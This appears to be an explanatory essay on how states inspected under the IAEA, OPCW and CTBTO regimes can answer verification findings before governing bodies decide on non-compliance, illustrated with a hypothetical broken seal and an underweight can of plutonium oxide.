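# The right of inspected states to answer draft verification findings

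## From an inspector's observation to a finding of breach

Under several arms control treaties, international inspectors visit plants, laboratories and military sites to check that governments are keeping their promises. The inspectors belong to the verification secretariat, a permanent international staff that takes measurements, analyses them and reports the results. The governing body, a committee of states, receives the reports and decides what they mean. A government whose site looks suspicious can usually explain itself to the inspector on the spot, in writing, and before the governing body. These opportunities make up the inspected state's right to answer. The secretariat's reports can lead to sanctions, and its findings from samples and instruments are sometimes wrong.

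### The three organisations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civil nuclear material stays in civil use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons commit not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on their nuclear material. By the IAEA's own count, its safeguards department has around 870 staff, including about 275 inspectors who travel regularly, and the system covers more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its governing body is the 35-state Board of Governors. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, and staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency.

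The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does similar work for the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2023, that work ranged from destroying the last declared stockpiles to checking the chemical industry (OPCW, 2024). Its secretariat reports to an Executive Council of 41 states, which answers to a conference of all the member states. A member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the territory of another member it suspects of a breach.

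The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) exists only in preparatory form, because its treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 named states have ratified it. The preparatory body nevertheless runs a worldwide network of seismic, radioactivity and sound sensors. Chalmers and Wingo (2024) point out in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that the test-ban data centre sends raw and processed readings to governments and leaves the judgement to them, whereas governments in the nuclear and chemical regimes can turn to a secretariat for help. Once the treaty is in force, a state that receives a direct request to clarify a suspicious event will have 48 hours to reply.

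No treaty on artificial intelligence has an inspectorate as of December 2026, so any account of how a state might answer a finding on AI rests on proposals and on comparison with these three bodies.

### A broken seal

In a hypothetical case, a plant stores forty cans of plutonium oxide behind a door that the IAEA has sealed. An inspector on a routine visit finds the seal broken.

A seal of this sort shows whether somebody has been in, but does not keep anyone out. Some seals log every opening electronically, while simpler kinds carry a unique number and markings that an inspector checks on site or back in Vienna. IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, and with so many in use, some will break for ordinary reasons. The IAEA (2022), in its glossary of safeguards terms, gives accidents and emergencies as examples, and adds that the agency should then be told by the fastest means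 available. The state's first chance to speak therefore came before the inspector arrived, when it could have reported the break itself, but in this case nobody did. Under the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the state had to report the break without delay if it made it possible to remove material.

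The state's next chance to respond comes during the inspection, when its representatives may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay the work. When the inspector asks what happened, the plant manager shows the work log and explains that a repair crew cut the wire to reach a leaking pipe. Chemical weapons inspections allow the same kind of exchange. India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, NACWC, cites a domestic law under which an officer accompanies each OPCW team, partly to clear up ambiguities as they arise.

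How seriously the IAEA takes the seal depends on whether it classes the problem as a discrepancy or an anomaly. A discrepancy is an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors observe, and often has a ready explanation. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or that stops the agency from drawing a conclusion. The IAEA lists signs of tampering with a seal as a possible anomaly. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, writes in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) that the state first gets an opportunity to explain either kind of problem.

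Even with a good explanation for the broken seal, the inspectors measure the cans again, because neither the seal nor the work log proves whether the material is still there. If all forty cans match the records, the episode will probably end as a line in a letter. Suppose instead that one can holds less than it should.

The IAEA now sends the state a written statement of inspection results, usually within 60 days, that lists the discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. In the invented case, the statement might record that the seal on the north door was open on 4 March and that the operator attributes this to a pipe repair on 20 February. It might also record that 39 cans matched the records and that one held less than declared, by more than measurement error can explain. The statement is preliminary because analysis may still be under way. The state can reply, but Findlay (2015)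 notes in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* that it can also stay silent.

Most problems go no further than about this stage. According to Findlay, the head of the safeguards department gives the Director General a monthly list of discrepancies and anomalies, most of them minor, with causes such as equipment failure. If the missing plutonium remains unaccounted for, the Director General can raise it with the government at a higher level and then report it to the Board. The state's ambassador may respond when the Board meets, and the state may even hold a seat on the Board.

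The last step is the Board's decision. Under the model agreement, the Board can act on a finding that the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion took place, without concluding that anyone diverted plutonium. Before it acts, it must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. A plausible explanation about a pipe will not be enough if the can is still short, because the agency still cannot account for the material. The agreement lets a state take many disputes to arbitration, but not a dispute about this finding by the Board.

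### Findings and determinations

Two different acts have now come up, and ordinary speech tends to run them together. A finding is a statement of fact by the secretariat about what it saw, measured or could not establish. A determination of non-compliance is a decision by the governing body that a state has broken its obligations. "One can held less than declared" is a finding. That the state violated its safeguards agreement is a determination, and only the Board can make it. (The Board's conclusion that the agency cannot verify non-diversion goes by the name of a finding in the model agreement, but it belongs with the Board's decisions.)

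The IAEA's Statute is unclear about who decides whether a state has complied. Article XII.C makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance" and for reporting any non-compliance, but it also refers to non-compliance which the Board "finds to have occurred". In practice, the decision now rests firmly with the Board. Findlay writes that in 2003 the secretariat decided it no longer had to use the word "non-compliance" in every case. He thinks this was right because it keeps the secretariat's role technical and makes governments answer for the accusation.

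The secretariat's reports have not always led the Board to find non-compliance. By 2015, the secretariat had reported eight states to the Board for violating their safeguards agreements. The Board declared six of them in non-compliance (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria), but not Egypt or South Korea. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, still counted six cases. A finding of non-compliance concerns only the safeguards agreement, and Heinonen stresses that the IAEA has no authority to rule on whether a state has kept all its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

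The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out this division more plainly. Under Article IX, the final report of a challenge inspection contains factual findings and an assessment of how much access and cooperation the team received. The Executive Council then considers whether any non-compliance has occurred and whether the state that requested the inspection abused its right to do so. Routine reports follow the same division, and the template that the OPCW (2015) issued for certain industrial sites describes the document as a "factual, final report". A shortfall need not lead to a determination of non-compliance. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) describes responses that begin with informal clarification and technical help, and go on to Council decisions that set specific targets for the state.

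A finding of fact is hard to separate from a finding of breach when the fact is itself the forbidden act. In 2020 an OPCW investigation team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. This was formally a finding of fact, but because the convention forbids any use of chemical weapons, it left member states little to decide about whether a breach had occurred. *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a commentary on the blog Arms Control Law, described it as the first time the secretariat had formally charged a member with breaking that ban. Governments still decided the consequences. The Executive Council adopted a decision in July 2020, and in April 2021 the conference of member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

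A state needs different material to answer a finding than to defend itself before the governing body. To answer a finding, it needs factual evidence, such as a recalibrated scale, a delivery note or a second measurement. Before the governing body, it can also accept the facts and argue about what they amount to, or show that it has corrected the problem.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm is a finding that points to a breach where there was none. In the invented case, this would mean that the repair crew really did cut the wire and a faulty scale produced the shortfall. A false clearance occurs when the agency accepts an explanation that hides a real breach. In the same case, somebody would have taken plutonium, forged the work log and blamed the scale, and the agency would have closed the file.

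Nuclear accountants can calculate part of the risk of a false alarm in advance. They compare the material that should be present with the material they measure. The difference is almost never exactly zero, so they raise an alarm only when it falls outside a band around zero. On the usual statistical assumptions, a band of two standard deviations either side flags about 4.6 per cent of accounts with no material missing, and a band of three flags about 0.3 per cent. But the wider band also lets larger real losses go unnoticed. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm probability at around 1 per cent, to limit the number of baseless anomalies its staff must investigate. At that rate, a thousand accounts with no material missing would still produce about ten alarms.

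A threshold can also exclude a discrepancy that inspectors have reason to report. When inspectors first compared North Korea's declared nuclear material with their own results in the early 1990s, the gap was 60 grams, by Findlay's account, below the 100-gram threshold for a formal discrepancy. Heinonen, then an inspector, wanted to inform the Director General anyway because he suspected undeclared material and the government had been evasive. The staff argued at length before they reported the gap to the Director General.

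A missed signal of that sort differs from a false clearance, in which inspectors notice something but then believe a wrong account of it. Inspectors can check honestly and still miss a diversion, because the IAEA plans its sampling at standard levels, and even the one it calls high aims for a 90 per cent chance of catching one. The right to answer affects only what happens after inspectors notice something, when the same conversation with the plant manager can remove a false alarm or create a false clearance. No formula gives the odds of a false clearance, since they depend on how well officials test what they hear.

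### What a state may be entitled to

The right to answer is a bundle, and treaties hand out its parts separately.

- To be told. The model nuclear agreement obliges the IAEA to inform the state of inspection results and of the conclusions it draws from them. The other rights are worth little without this one, since nobody can rebut a finding they have not seen.
- To explain. This is often a duty as well. The IAEA can require a state to clarify any report it has submitted. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has at most ten days to answer another party's request for clarification, and must set out how its information resolves the doubt.
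- To keep duplicate evidence, such as part of a sample or a copy of a photograph, so that the state's own experts can repeat the analysis. In nuclear plants it can work the other way round: the operator takes the sample and the inspectors obtain the duplicate.
- To comment on a text. The state receives the written finding before it goes further and has a set time, the comment period, in which to dispute facts, wording or omissions. The secretariat may or may not change anything as a result.
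- To have comments annexed. The state's reply then travels with the report, and the governing body reads both, even if the inspectors reject every word of the reply.
- To be heard by the governing body. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may take part in the Executive Council's review of a challenge inspection, and the Director-General must pass its assessment on to the Council.

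A state can have some of these rights without the others. The model nuclear agreement requires the IAEA to tell the state its results and the Board to hear the state's reassurances, but it does not entitle the state to comment on a draft of the Director General's report.

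## Three views of how far the right to answer should go

In each case, someone has to decide how long to wait for a state's answer before telling the Board about a problem. With the underweight can of plutonium oxide, the IAEA could hold its report until the plant has recalibrated its scale, or tell the Board at once while the plant checks the scale. The Director General could also call the state's ambassador and wait for the state's response. Each option has supporters, but few of them would choose it in every case.

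### Hearing the state first

Governments that expect to receive inspectors are the firmest supporters of hearing the suspected state before a matter goes further. In the test-ban negotiations of the 1990s, Israel, India and Pakistan were among the states that wanted consultation with the suspected state to be compulsory. According to Chalmers and Wingo, they wanted it to take place before the treaty's Executive Council considered a request for an on-site inspection. Some delegations also wanted a technical or scientific group to assess the state's explanation first. Russia took a similar position in 2018, after the nerve agent attack on Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England. Britain had questioned Moscow through ordinary diplomatic channels. Russia replied that Britain should have used the clarification procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention and supplied "material evidence". India and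 Iran also called for formal procedure.

They argue in part that irregularities usually have mundane causes. In *IAEA safeguards* (2022), John Carlson, a safeguards specialist at the VCDNP, lists misunderstanding, miscommunication, poor training and weak national regulators as causes of failure to declare nuclear material, one of the more serious kinds of irregularity. He finds all of these problems in the cases of South Korea and Egypt. Egypt said it had been unsure what it had to declare when researchers used small quantities of material.

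The state may also be the only party with the facts that would settle the matter. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects called thrips from an aircraft that had flown over the island. The United States produced the flight manifest and the aircraft's specifications to show that the tanks in question would have been full of fuel, which nobody could have learned from the infested fields.

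The same episode shows how an accusation can do harm without succeeding. Eighty-one parties to the Biological Weapons Convention met to hear Cuba's complaint, and only North Korea judged that the United States had broken the treaty. But the process ended without a definitive conclusion, so it did not clear the United States. Chalmers and Wingo suspect that Cuba may have achieved its aim simply by airing the charge.

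The negotiators of the model nuclear agreement had a similar worry. According to a 1984 history of the talks by American participants, which Carlson draws on, states wanted some protection against "trivial" issues unrelated to diversion, and they got the clause that obliges the Board to let a state reassure it. On Carlson's reading, the IAEA must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation before it draws a negative conclusion, and the Board cannot conclude that material was diverted just because it doesn't know what happened to it. The Board needs enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not.

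The clause falls short of what the strictest supporters of a prior hearing want, because it restrains the Board's decision but leaves the secretariat free to report. It can also work against the state. The negotiators saw that a government that passes up its chance to reassure the Board gives the Board another reason to act. Where a state has failed to declare material, Carlson presumes that the failure may be part of a diversion strategy and puts the burden on the state to show otherwise.

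Iran answers the Director General's reports after they are issued, through "explanatory notes" from its mission in Vienna. IRNA's *Iran releases note on Grossi's reports to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024) carried one that commented on two reports. Another, the Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), reached the IAEA on 3 June 2025, three days after the date of the report it answered, and the secretariat circulated it to all member states at Iran's request. On 12 June, Iran's ambassador told the Board of "serious concerns" about the report's content and referred governors to the note (Najafi, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi*, 2025). He referred them to another note that November (Najafi, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, 2025). The governors can therefore read Iran's objections beside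 the report, but the objections come too late to change its wording. The three-day turnaround suggests that an experienced mission could comment on a draft without delaying it for long, though new measurements or a search of old records would take more time.

### Reporting at once and hearing the state in parallel

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, has argued for years that the agency and its Board wait too long. *Safeguards Noncompliance* (Goldschmidt 2010) calls the international response to non-compliance the weakest link in the non-proliferation regime. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Goldschmidt 2018), an article for the Arms Control Association, says that once the safeguards department detects non-compliance, "time is of the essence in reporting it". The article describes the failure to declare Iran in non-compliance in November 2003 as a damaging precedent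 whose effects were still felt fifteen years later.

The main reason to hurry is that a guilty state can use the time to get rid of evidence. In Syria, the IAEA asked to visit a desert site where Israel had bombed a building that the agency later judged "very likely" to have been a reactor. Goldschmidt (2009) notes in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that large-scale clearing and levelling, and the removal of large containers, soon followed. He thought the Board should have given Syria 30 days to open the site and provide its records, with a special inspection if it refused.

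Other safeguards veterans tell similar stories. Heinonen complained to Findlay that Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General from 1997 to 2009, sometimes suggested delaying a report until the situation was clearer. Heinonen thought this gave the "guilty party" time to fix the problem before inspectors returned. Carlson recalled that South Korean officials once turned inspectors away from a laboratory and told them to come back in a year, because the country had signed but not yet ratified the agreement that would give them wider access. The refusal was legally defensible, but a year was long enough to remove any evidence.

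Under Goldschmidt's proposal, the Board would announce that any special report on a single state counts as a report of non-compliance unless the report says otherwise. This would stop governments from arguing over the secretariat's choice of words. Iran did this when it claimed that the Board had no legal basis for reporting it to the Security Council in 2006, since the inspectors had never concluded that there was any "non-compliance". The state could still answer, because Goldschmidt accepts that the Board need not make a formal finding if the circumstances do not warrant one, but the charge would already be before the Board.

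Goldschmidt uses the case of Libya to answer the worry that this would harm innocent states. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Council welcomed Libya's cooperation, the United States began to lift sanctions the next month, and by January 2008 Libya had a seat on the Council. The example shows that a report need not lead to punishment. But Libya had admitted to a secret weapons programme and given it up, so its treatment is weak evidence of how a report would affect a state that truthfully denies the charge.

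Critics of the long Iran inquiry make the argument about time more bluntly. In FDD's *Amid New IAEA Reports, U.S. and E3 to Push Resolution* (2025), a briefing from a Washington think tank, Andrea Stricker says that Iran had "nearly eight years to explain" its covert nuclear work. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) quotes an earlier resolution in which the agency's Board complained that issues remained open "despite numerous interactions with the Agency since 2019". Twelve days after that report, the Board of the IAEA (2025) adopted another resolution stressing the importance of timely cooperation. Critics like Stricker take the long exchange as a sign that Iran preferred not to answer, though it could in principle mean that the questions were hard.

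The test-ban treaty comes closest to giving parallel hearing a legal form. Several negotiators resisted compulsory clarification because the traces of an explosion that on-site inspectors would look for soon fade. The final text says that states "should, whenever possible" try to clear up a doubt first, but they keep their right to request an inspection. A state that requests one must report what clarification it obtained or explain why it sought none. The Executive Council then has 96 hours to decide on the request, and within that time the secretariat seeks an explanation from the suspected state. Chalmers and Wingo wonder what clarification anyone could obtain so quickly. The treaty is not in force, so the procedure has not been tested in practice.

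### Leaving room for judgement

Findlay distrusts any fixed order of steps. None of the eight cases that the secretariat had taken to the Board by 2015 followed the path set out in the IAEA's Statute, and he argues that the process cannot be made "machine-like and automatic". Rules based on quantity, for example, would have failed, because North Korea and South Korea both left fairly small amounts of nuclear material undeclared, but only in North Korea did this turn out to be the first sign of a weapons programme.

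Findlay wants to protect a set of informal tools. Staff can describe extra access to a site as a "visit", which is easier for a government to accept than an inspection. The Director General can call in the ambassador, write to a minister or fly to the capital, as ElBaradei did with Libya. He can also brief the Board orally, without a written report. In Romania's case in 1992, the Board received only an oral report because the problem had already been resolved. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, adds that the Director General and the Board need this latitude to distinguish inadvertent breaches from wilful ones.

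Settling a matter at a low level avoids embarrassing the state if the breach was innocent, or the IAEA if its inspectors were wrong. It also lets the IAEA use the threat of a report to the Board, which it can do only before the report is written. That threat alone seems to have made Egypt hurry back into compliance. Findlay points out that a Director General who disliked Goldschmidt's rule could cancel its effect by stating in each report that it was not a report of non-compliance.

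Chalmers and Wingo reach a similar position from the chemical and biological treaties. In 2003 Britain described how it had followed up doubts about other states' chemical declarations during the convention's first six years. It wrote to the governments concerned, usually received written replies, and in most cases held follow-up talks. Some states corrected their declarations, and some invited British officials to visit a site. In other cases Britain could not be completely assured because accurate information about past activities no longer existed. Britain had kept all of this informal and confidential, but said it would request a challenge inspection without consulting the state first if a concern was serious and urgent enough.

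The public disputes that Chalmers and Wingo studied went much worse, and none had produced a clear statement of compliance or non-compliance. When 45 states formally asked Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, Russia released confidential correspondence and replied with its own questions. In 2022, Russia used the consultation procedure of the Biological Weapons Convention to accuse Ukraine and the United States, and submitted 23 working papers and 184 pages of scanned documents, some of them illegible. Smaller delegations would have struggled to check even a fraction of this material.

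The comparison probably makes quiet diplomacy look more effective than it is. Bitter disputes are more likely than easy ones to become public, so the failures may result more from the disputes than from the procedure. Private successes are also hard to count, as Chalmers and Wingo acknowledge. They doubt that low-level talks could settle a suspicion as serious as that of a nuclear explosion, and they see some value in formal meetings, which at least contain a dispute and give its outcome legitimacy.

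Flexibility also depends heavily on the Director General, who exercises it. Findlay concedes that a state that asks for more time may be hiding evidence, and believes that Iran and Syria did so. The Director General then has to rely on the available evidence and, Findlay presumes, on intuition. He may also have a motive to wait, since a case that reaches the Security Council brings the agency more work and more politics, often with no extra money. The secretariat's record is only somewhat reassuring, since by Findlay's count it had detected only one major case, North Korea's, by itself.

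### The points in dispute

All three camps would let the inspected state answer to some extent. They disagree on five matters, though their positions overlap on some of them.

- How much the inspectors tell the state before it answers. Findlay thinks an accused state is right to ask for as much of the evidence as possible. But some of it comes from intelligence agencies, and its release could expose their methods or endanger informants. Disclosure may also show a guilty state what to clean up.

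- Who controls the text. The IAEA's own staff have fought over this without any help from inspected states. By one account Hans Blix, ElBaradei's predecessor, left the experts' drafts alone because he had consulted widely beforehand. ElBaradei had the reports finished in his own office, where the number of advisers doubled to ten. Technical staff tend to suspect such editing of being political, while Findlay considers it part of a manager's job. A right to comment on drafts would let the accused government into the same struggle.

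- Who may watch. Privacy makes it easier for a government to admit a mistake. Publicity makes it harder to ignore a question, and Goldschmidt reports that states have often become more cooperative after the secretariat named them in its annual safeguards report to members. Findlay, for all his sympathy with quiet settlements, wants that report published.

- How often replies correct the inspectors' errors. If they often do, a draft is worth delaying for them. If they seldom do, the wait mainly benefits states with something to hide. Carlson, Goldschmidt and Findlay argue this from individual cases, and a handful of famous ones cannot supply a rate.

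- What delay costs. This varies with the evidence and with what the state can do in the meantime. A can of plutonium oxide under a fresh seal will still be there in a month, whereas the traces of an underground explosion may be gone.

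## Nuclear safeguards: what the state is told before a report

In nuclear safeguards, a state usually learns about a problem well before the IAEA's Board of Governors does. The IAEA sends each state regular statements about its nuclear accounts, asks about inconsistencies, and can send inspectors back to check the answers. The rules for this early stage are detailed, but they become less so as a matter nears the Board.

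### When a discrepancy becomes a possible anomaly

In the 2022 edition of its glossary, the IAEA uses "safeguards implementation issue" for anything it finds in its safeguards work that needs clarification or follow-up. Discrepancies and anomalies are narrower categories. If nobody can satisfactorily explain a discrepancy, the IAEA may determine that declared material is unaccountably missing. An anomaly is more serious because it might point to diversion or misuse, or keep the IAEA from drawing a conclusion about the state.

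Most of these problems turn out to be harmless. According to *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a technical report from a programme of assistance to the agency, they "normally" have innocent causes. On that view, staff follow them up to find out which ones matter.

For many years the IAEA sorted discrepancies by the amount of material involved. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, it classed a discrepancy as a possible anomaly if it involved at least one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a nuclear explosive might be made. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or ten tonnes of natural uranium, which needs far more processing. Heinonen, in his 2020 study for UNIDIR, gives the same rule and adds that such a possible anomaly goes to the Director General.

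Suppose each of the forty cans in the invented store should hold 2 kilograms of plutonium, and the light one holds 1.5. The missing half-kilogram is a sixteenth of a significant quantity, so under the 2001 rule it would, on its own, have stayed a discrepancy. Four empty cans, a shortfall of 8 kilograms, would have been a possible anomaly. The rule was easy to apply, but a thief could stay below its threshold by taking half a kilogram in each of sixteen accounting periods, which would add up to enough for a bomb.

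The 2022 edition dropped the figure. A discrepancy now becomes a possible anomaly if it involves "a significant inventory difference" between the material that should be present and the material the IAEA can account for. The definition gives no number for "significant", so the missing half-kilogram might now qualify.

The IAEA also changed its examples of possible anomalies, and some of the changes affect how much depends on the state's answer. The 2001 list included the detachment of IAEA seals from equipment by anyone other than IAEA staff, so removing a seal for an honest repair could have counted. The corresponding 2022 entry applies only if there is evidence of tampering. A new entry covers any question or inconsistency that remains unresolved after follow-up, so a poor answer can turn a small query into a possible anomaly, whatever the amount of material. Another new entry covers failure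 to attain a safeguards objective in a state "regardless of the reason", so the state need not be at fault.

These definitions are not binding. The IAEA states in the glossary that the document has no legal status and should not be used to settle disputes about what safeguards agreements mean. A government that thinks inspectors have exaggerated its problem can argue for a milder label, but it cannot require the agency to use one.

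### What the IAEA puts in writing

According to Heinonen, the state first gets a chance to explain both discrepancies and anomalies. He does not say how much the inspectors must disclose at that point, or how long the state has. However, the state automatically receives a good deal of information in regular statements, which the IAEA lists in its glossary. These include the reports on results and conclusions that paragraph 90 of the model agreement requires, and three statements under Article 10 of the Additional Protocol, an optional supplement to the agreement.

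| What the IAEA sends | What the state learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on inspection results, paragraph 90(a) | What inspectors did at each facility, any discrepancies, and whether they are resolved | Usually within 60 days of the inspection |
| Statement on conclusions, paragraph 90(b) | How much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area | Usually within 60 days of the end of the month in which the IAEA checked the stock |
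| Book inventory statement | How much material the state should hold, according to its own reports | Twice a year |
| Import communication | Foreign shipments and receipts that do not match | Every three months |
| Transfer statement | Domestic and foreign transfers that do not match | Twice a year |
| Statement on timeliness | Delays in the state's accounting reports | Twice a year |
| Article 10.a statement | What inspectors did under the Additional Protocol | Within 60 days of the activity |
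| Article 10.b statement | Results on questions the IAEA has raised with the state | As soon as possible, and within 30 days of establishing the results |
| Article 10.c statement | The IAEA's conclusions from its work under the protocol | Once a year |

The statement on conclusions is particularly useful to a state that wants to contest a finding. Under the model agreement, the IAEA must give the amount of material unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy of the measurement. If the plant's managers are told the account is half a kilogram short, give or take 20 grams, they can recalibrate the scale and check whether a plausible error would explain the shortfall. They could do much less if they were told only that a can was underweight.

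Some of the other statements concern very small amounts. The IAEA omits a mismatch from its import communications only if it is below about 0.002 of a significant quantity, or 16 grams of plutonium. It may therefore routinely tell a government about a 20-gram mismatch in shipping records. States also attach short notes to their inventory change reports to explain the changes, so the IAEA may already have the reason for a puzzling entry before it asks.

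The formal statements are too slow for the most urgent cases. In 2001 the IAEA aimed to detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, because a state with everything else ready might quickly turn such material into weapon parts. It allowed itself longer in states where it had already concluded that there was no undeclared material. A letter that arrives after 60 days is too late to first raise such a loss with the state, so inspectors have to ask their questions on the spot or soon afterwards.

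The statements also leave out much of the reasoning. A group within the safeguards department evaluates everything the IAEA knows about a state, including satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments. It writes an evaluation report, which committees within the department then review. The IAEA describes this report as internal, and it does not appear among the documents that go to the state. Most of the information in it comes from the state itself or from inspections, but Heinonen points out that the IAEA usually needs outside intelligence to find secret facilities. If a suspicion began with another country's intelligence, the inspected state is unlikely to learn of it from a paragraph 90 statement on a declared plant.

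### Checking the explanation

Even if a state's reply is plausible, the IAEA can use a routine inspection to check the state's information on the possible causes of missing material, or of a difference between what one plant shipped and another received. Inspectors can measure every item in a store of forty cans, but in a plant with thousands of items they usually work from a sample. If they find a defective item, they may draw up a follow-up sampling plan and measure more.

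Routine inspectors have access only to agreed points in a facility and to specified records. If the plant manager blames the shortfall on a faulty scale that has since been sent to a workshop in another town, the inspectors' routine access probably does not cover the workshop. The state can invite them there. If it does not, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, which may cover more places and information than a routine one.

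One legal ground for a special inspection is that the information from the state, "including explanations from the State", is not adequate for the IAEA to do its job. A weak reply therefore widens what the agency may ask to see. The two sides must consult at once, and the IAEA obtains the additional access by agreement with the state. If the state refuses, the Director General can take the matter to the Board, as happened with North Korea in 1993.

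### Access first, conclusions later

The 1972 model agreement requires the Board to let the state reassure the agency. The Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997, creates a similar duty at a much earlier stage. States that accept the protocol give inspectors wider access and give the IAEA more information, such as descriptions of buildings on nuclear sites and details of nuclear-related manufacturing. Article 4.d applies when the IAEA has a question about this information or finds an inconsistency in it.

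The IAEA must give the state an opportunity to clarify the matter and help resolve it, normally before asking for access to the place concerned. If the agency considers that delay would defeat the purpose of going there, it can ask for access first and hear the explanation later. In either case, it must not draw a conclusion until the state has had this opportunity.

If a state had declared a building as a warehouse but satellite images showed a new ventilation stack on the roof, the IAEA would ordinarily write to the government about it. The government might reply that a tenant had put in a paint shop, and enclose the lease. Inspectors might still want to see the building. If the agency feared that someone would scrub the walls before the government replied, it could send inspectors to wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material first and ask about the stack afterwards. If the laboratory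 then found uranium, the IAEA could not conclude that the building had housed secret nuclear work until the state had been given a chance to offer another explanation, such as second-hand equipment that was already contaminated when it arrived.

Even an urgent visit gives the state some warning. The IAEA must give written notice, at least 24 hours ahead in most cases, stating its reasons and what the inspectors will do. If inspectors are already on a site to carry out an inspection or check a plant's design, the IAEA can give two hours' notice for a building there, or less in exceptional circumstances. The government therefore learns roughly what the IAEA is looking for before the inspectors arrive, although two hours would leave little time to remove evidence.

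Article 4.d partly satisfies both sides in the dispute over delay. Supporters of a prior hearing get one before any conclusion is reached, and inspectors can secure perishable evidence before the hearing, which meets much of Goldschmidt's complaint. But the IAEA alone judges whether delay would defeat the purpose of a visit. The article sets no fixed period for a reply and does not require the agency to disclose the source of its suspicion. It guarantees only an opportunity to clarify, so a state cannot block a conclusion indefinitely by declining to respond.

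The article also does not apply to every visit. The IAEA may visit places on a nuclear site selectively, to make sure that they contain no undeclared material, without having a particular question for the state to clarify. Where the IAEA does have a question, the state may negotiate limits on what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, but the limits must not stop inspectors from resolving the question. If the state cannot provide access to certain locations at all, it must make every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy the agency by other means.

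The protocol's negotiators also had to decide what the IAEA should tell the state after a visit. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, count this among the major issues in the committee that worked from the secretariat's draft of May 1996. Under the resulting Article 10, the IAEA must report an activity within 60 days of the visit and a result within 30 days of establishing it. Because establishing a result may take months of laboratory work, a state may receive confirmation that inspectors took wipe samples from the warehouse walls long before it receives the findings.

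These rules had not been tested in the IAEA's most serious cases by the time of Heinonen's UNIDIR study, because none of the eight states that the secretariat had reported to the Board had an additional protocol in force at the time. Those cases therefore don't show whether the IAEA makes sparing use of its power to go in before hearing from the state, or whether having to hear from the state before drawing any conclusion slows the agency down when the stakes are high.

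### How the Director General's report takes shape

Under the IAEA's Statute, as quoted by Findlay, inspectors who find non-compliance must tell the Director General, who "shall thereupon transmit" their report to the Board. Read literally, "thereupon" leaves the state no time to comment. In practice, the state has a chance to comment earlier, because staff treat an inconsistency as something to explain before they treat it as a breach. Findlay points out that the Statute covers the whole process in only one paragraph, so the agency has had to work out most of it case by case.

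According to Heinonen's UNIDIR study, a joint team from the safeguards department and the secretariat's legal and policy-making offices normally writes the report. The same kind of team prepares the Director General's statements to the Board on the matter. The finished report goes to the Board as the Director General's own. An IAEA official told Findlay "you really don't want to know" when he tried to learn more about the process.

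The drafters have to decide how much detail to include, partly because the model agreement restricts what the IAEA may disclose. The IAEA may give the Board specific information about safeguards in a state, but only as far as the IAEA's responsibilities require. It may publish information on the nuclear material under safeguards, even in summarised form, only if the Board decides to do so and the states directly concerned agree. The agreement gives the state no comparable veto over a report to the Board.

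It is unclear whether a state ever sees the draft report. Heinonen explains who writes the report and what happens to it afterwards, but he mentions no stage at which the state reads or comments on it. The IAEA glossary's list of statements to states does not include drafts. Officials may still ask an ambassador about a sentence or check a date with the national authority, though neither source records this practice or rules it out.

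A state will normally know the questions behind the report by this point, and will have answered at least some of them. It may not know which of its answers the report will include, or how much weight the staff will give them. Any accused government would also want to influence the wording. In its written reports in 2003, for example, the secretariat referred to Iran's "failure to meet its obligations" and avoided the term "non-compliance". There is a good case for letting the state check dates, quantities and descriptions of its own plants, since it can often spot mistakes in them faster than anyone else. The case is weaker for passages in which the staff judge whether an explanation is credible, because a comment period would invite the government to bargain over that judgment.

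Heinonen adds that the secretariat can hold technical briefings before the Board meets and give the governors more detail than the written report contains. The briefings are not official statements, and the secretariat need not put them in writing, but the governors can take them into account. The state could therefore have to rebut claims recorded only in other people's notes. Oral reports and clarifications to the Board itself do go into the official record.

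### The state's position before the Board

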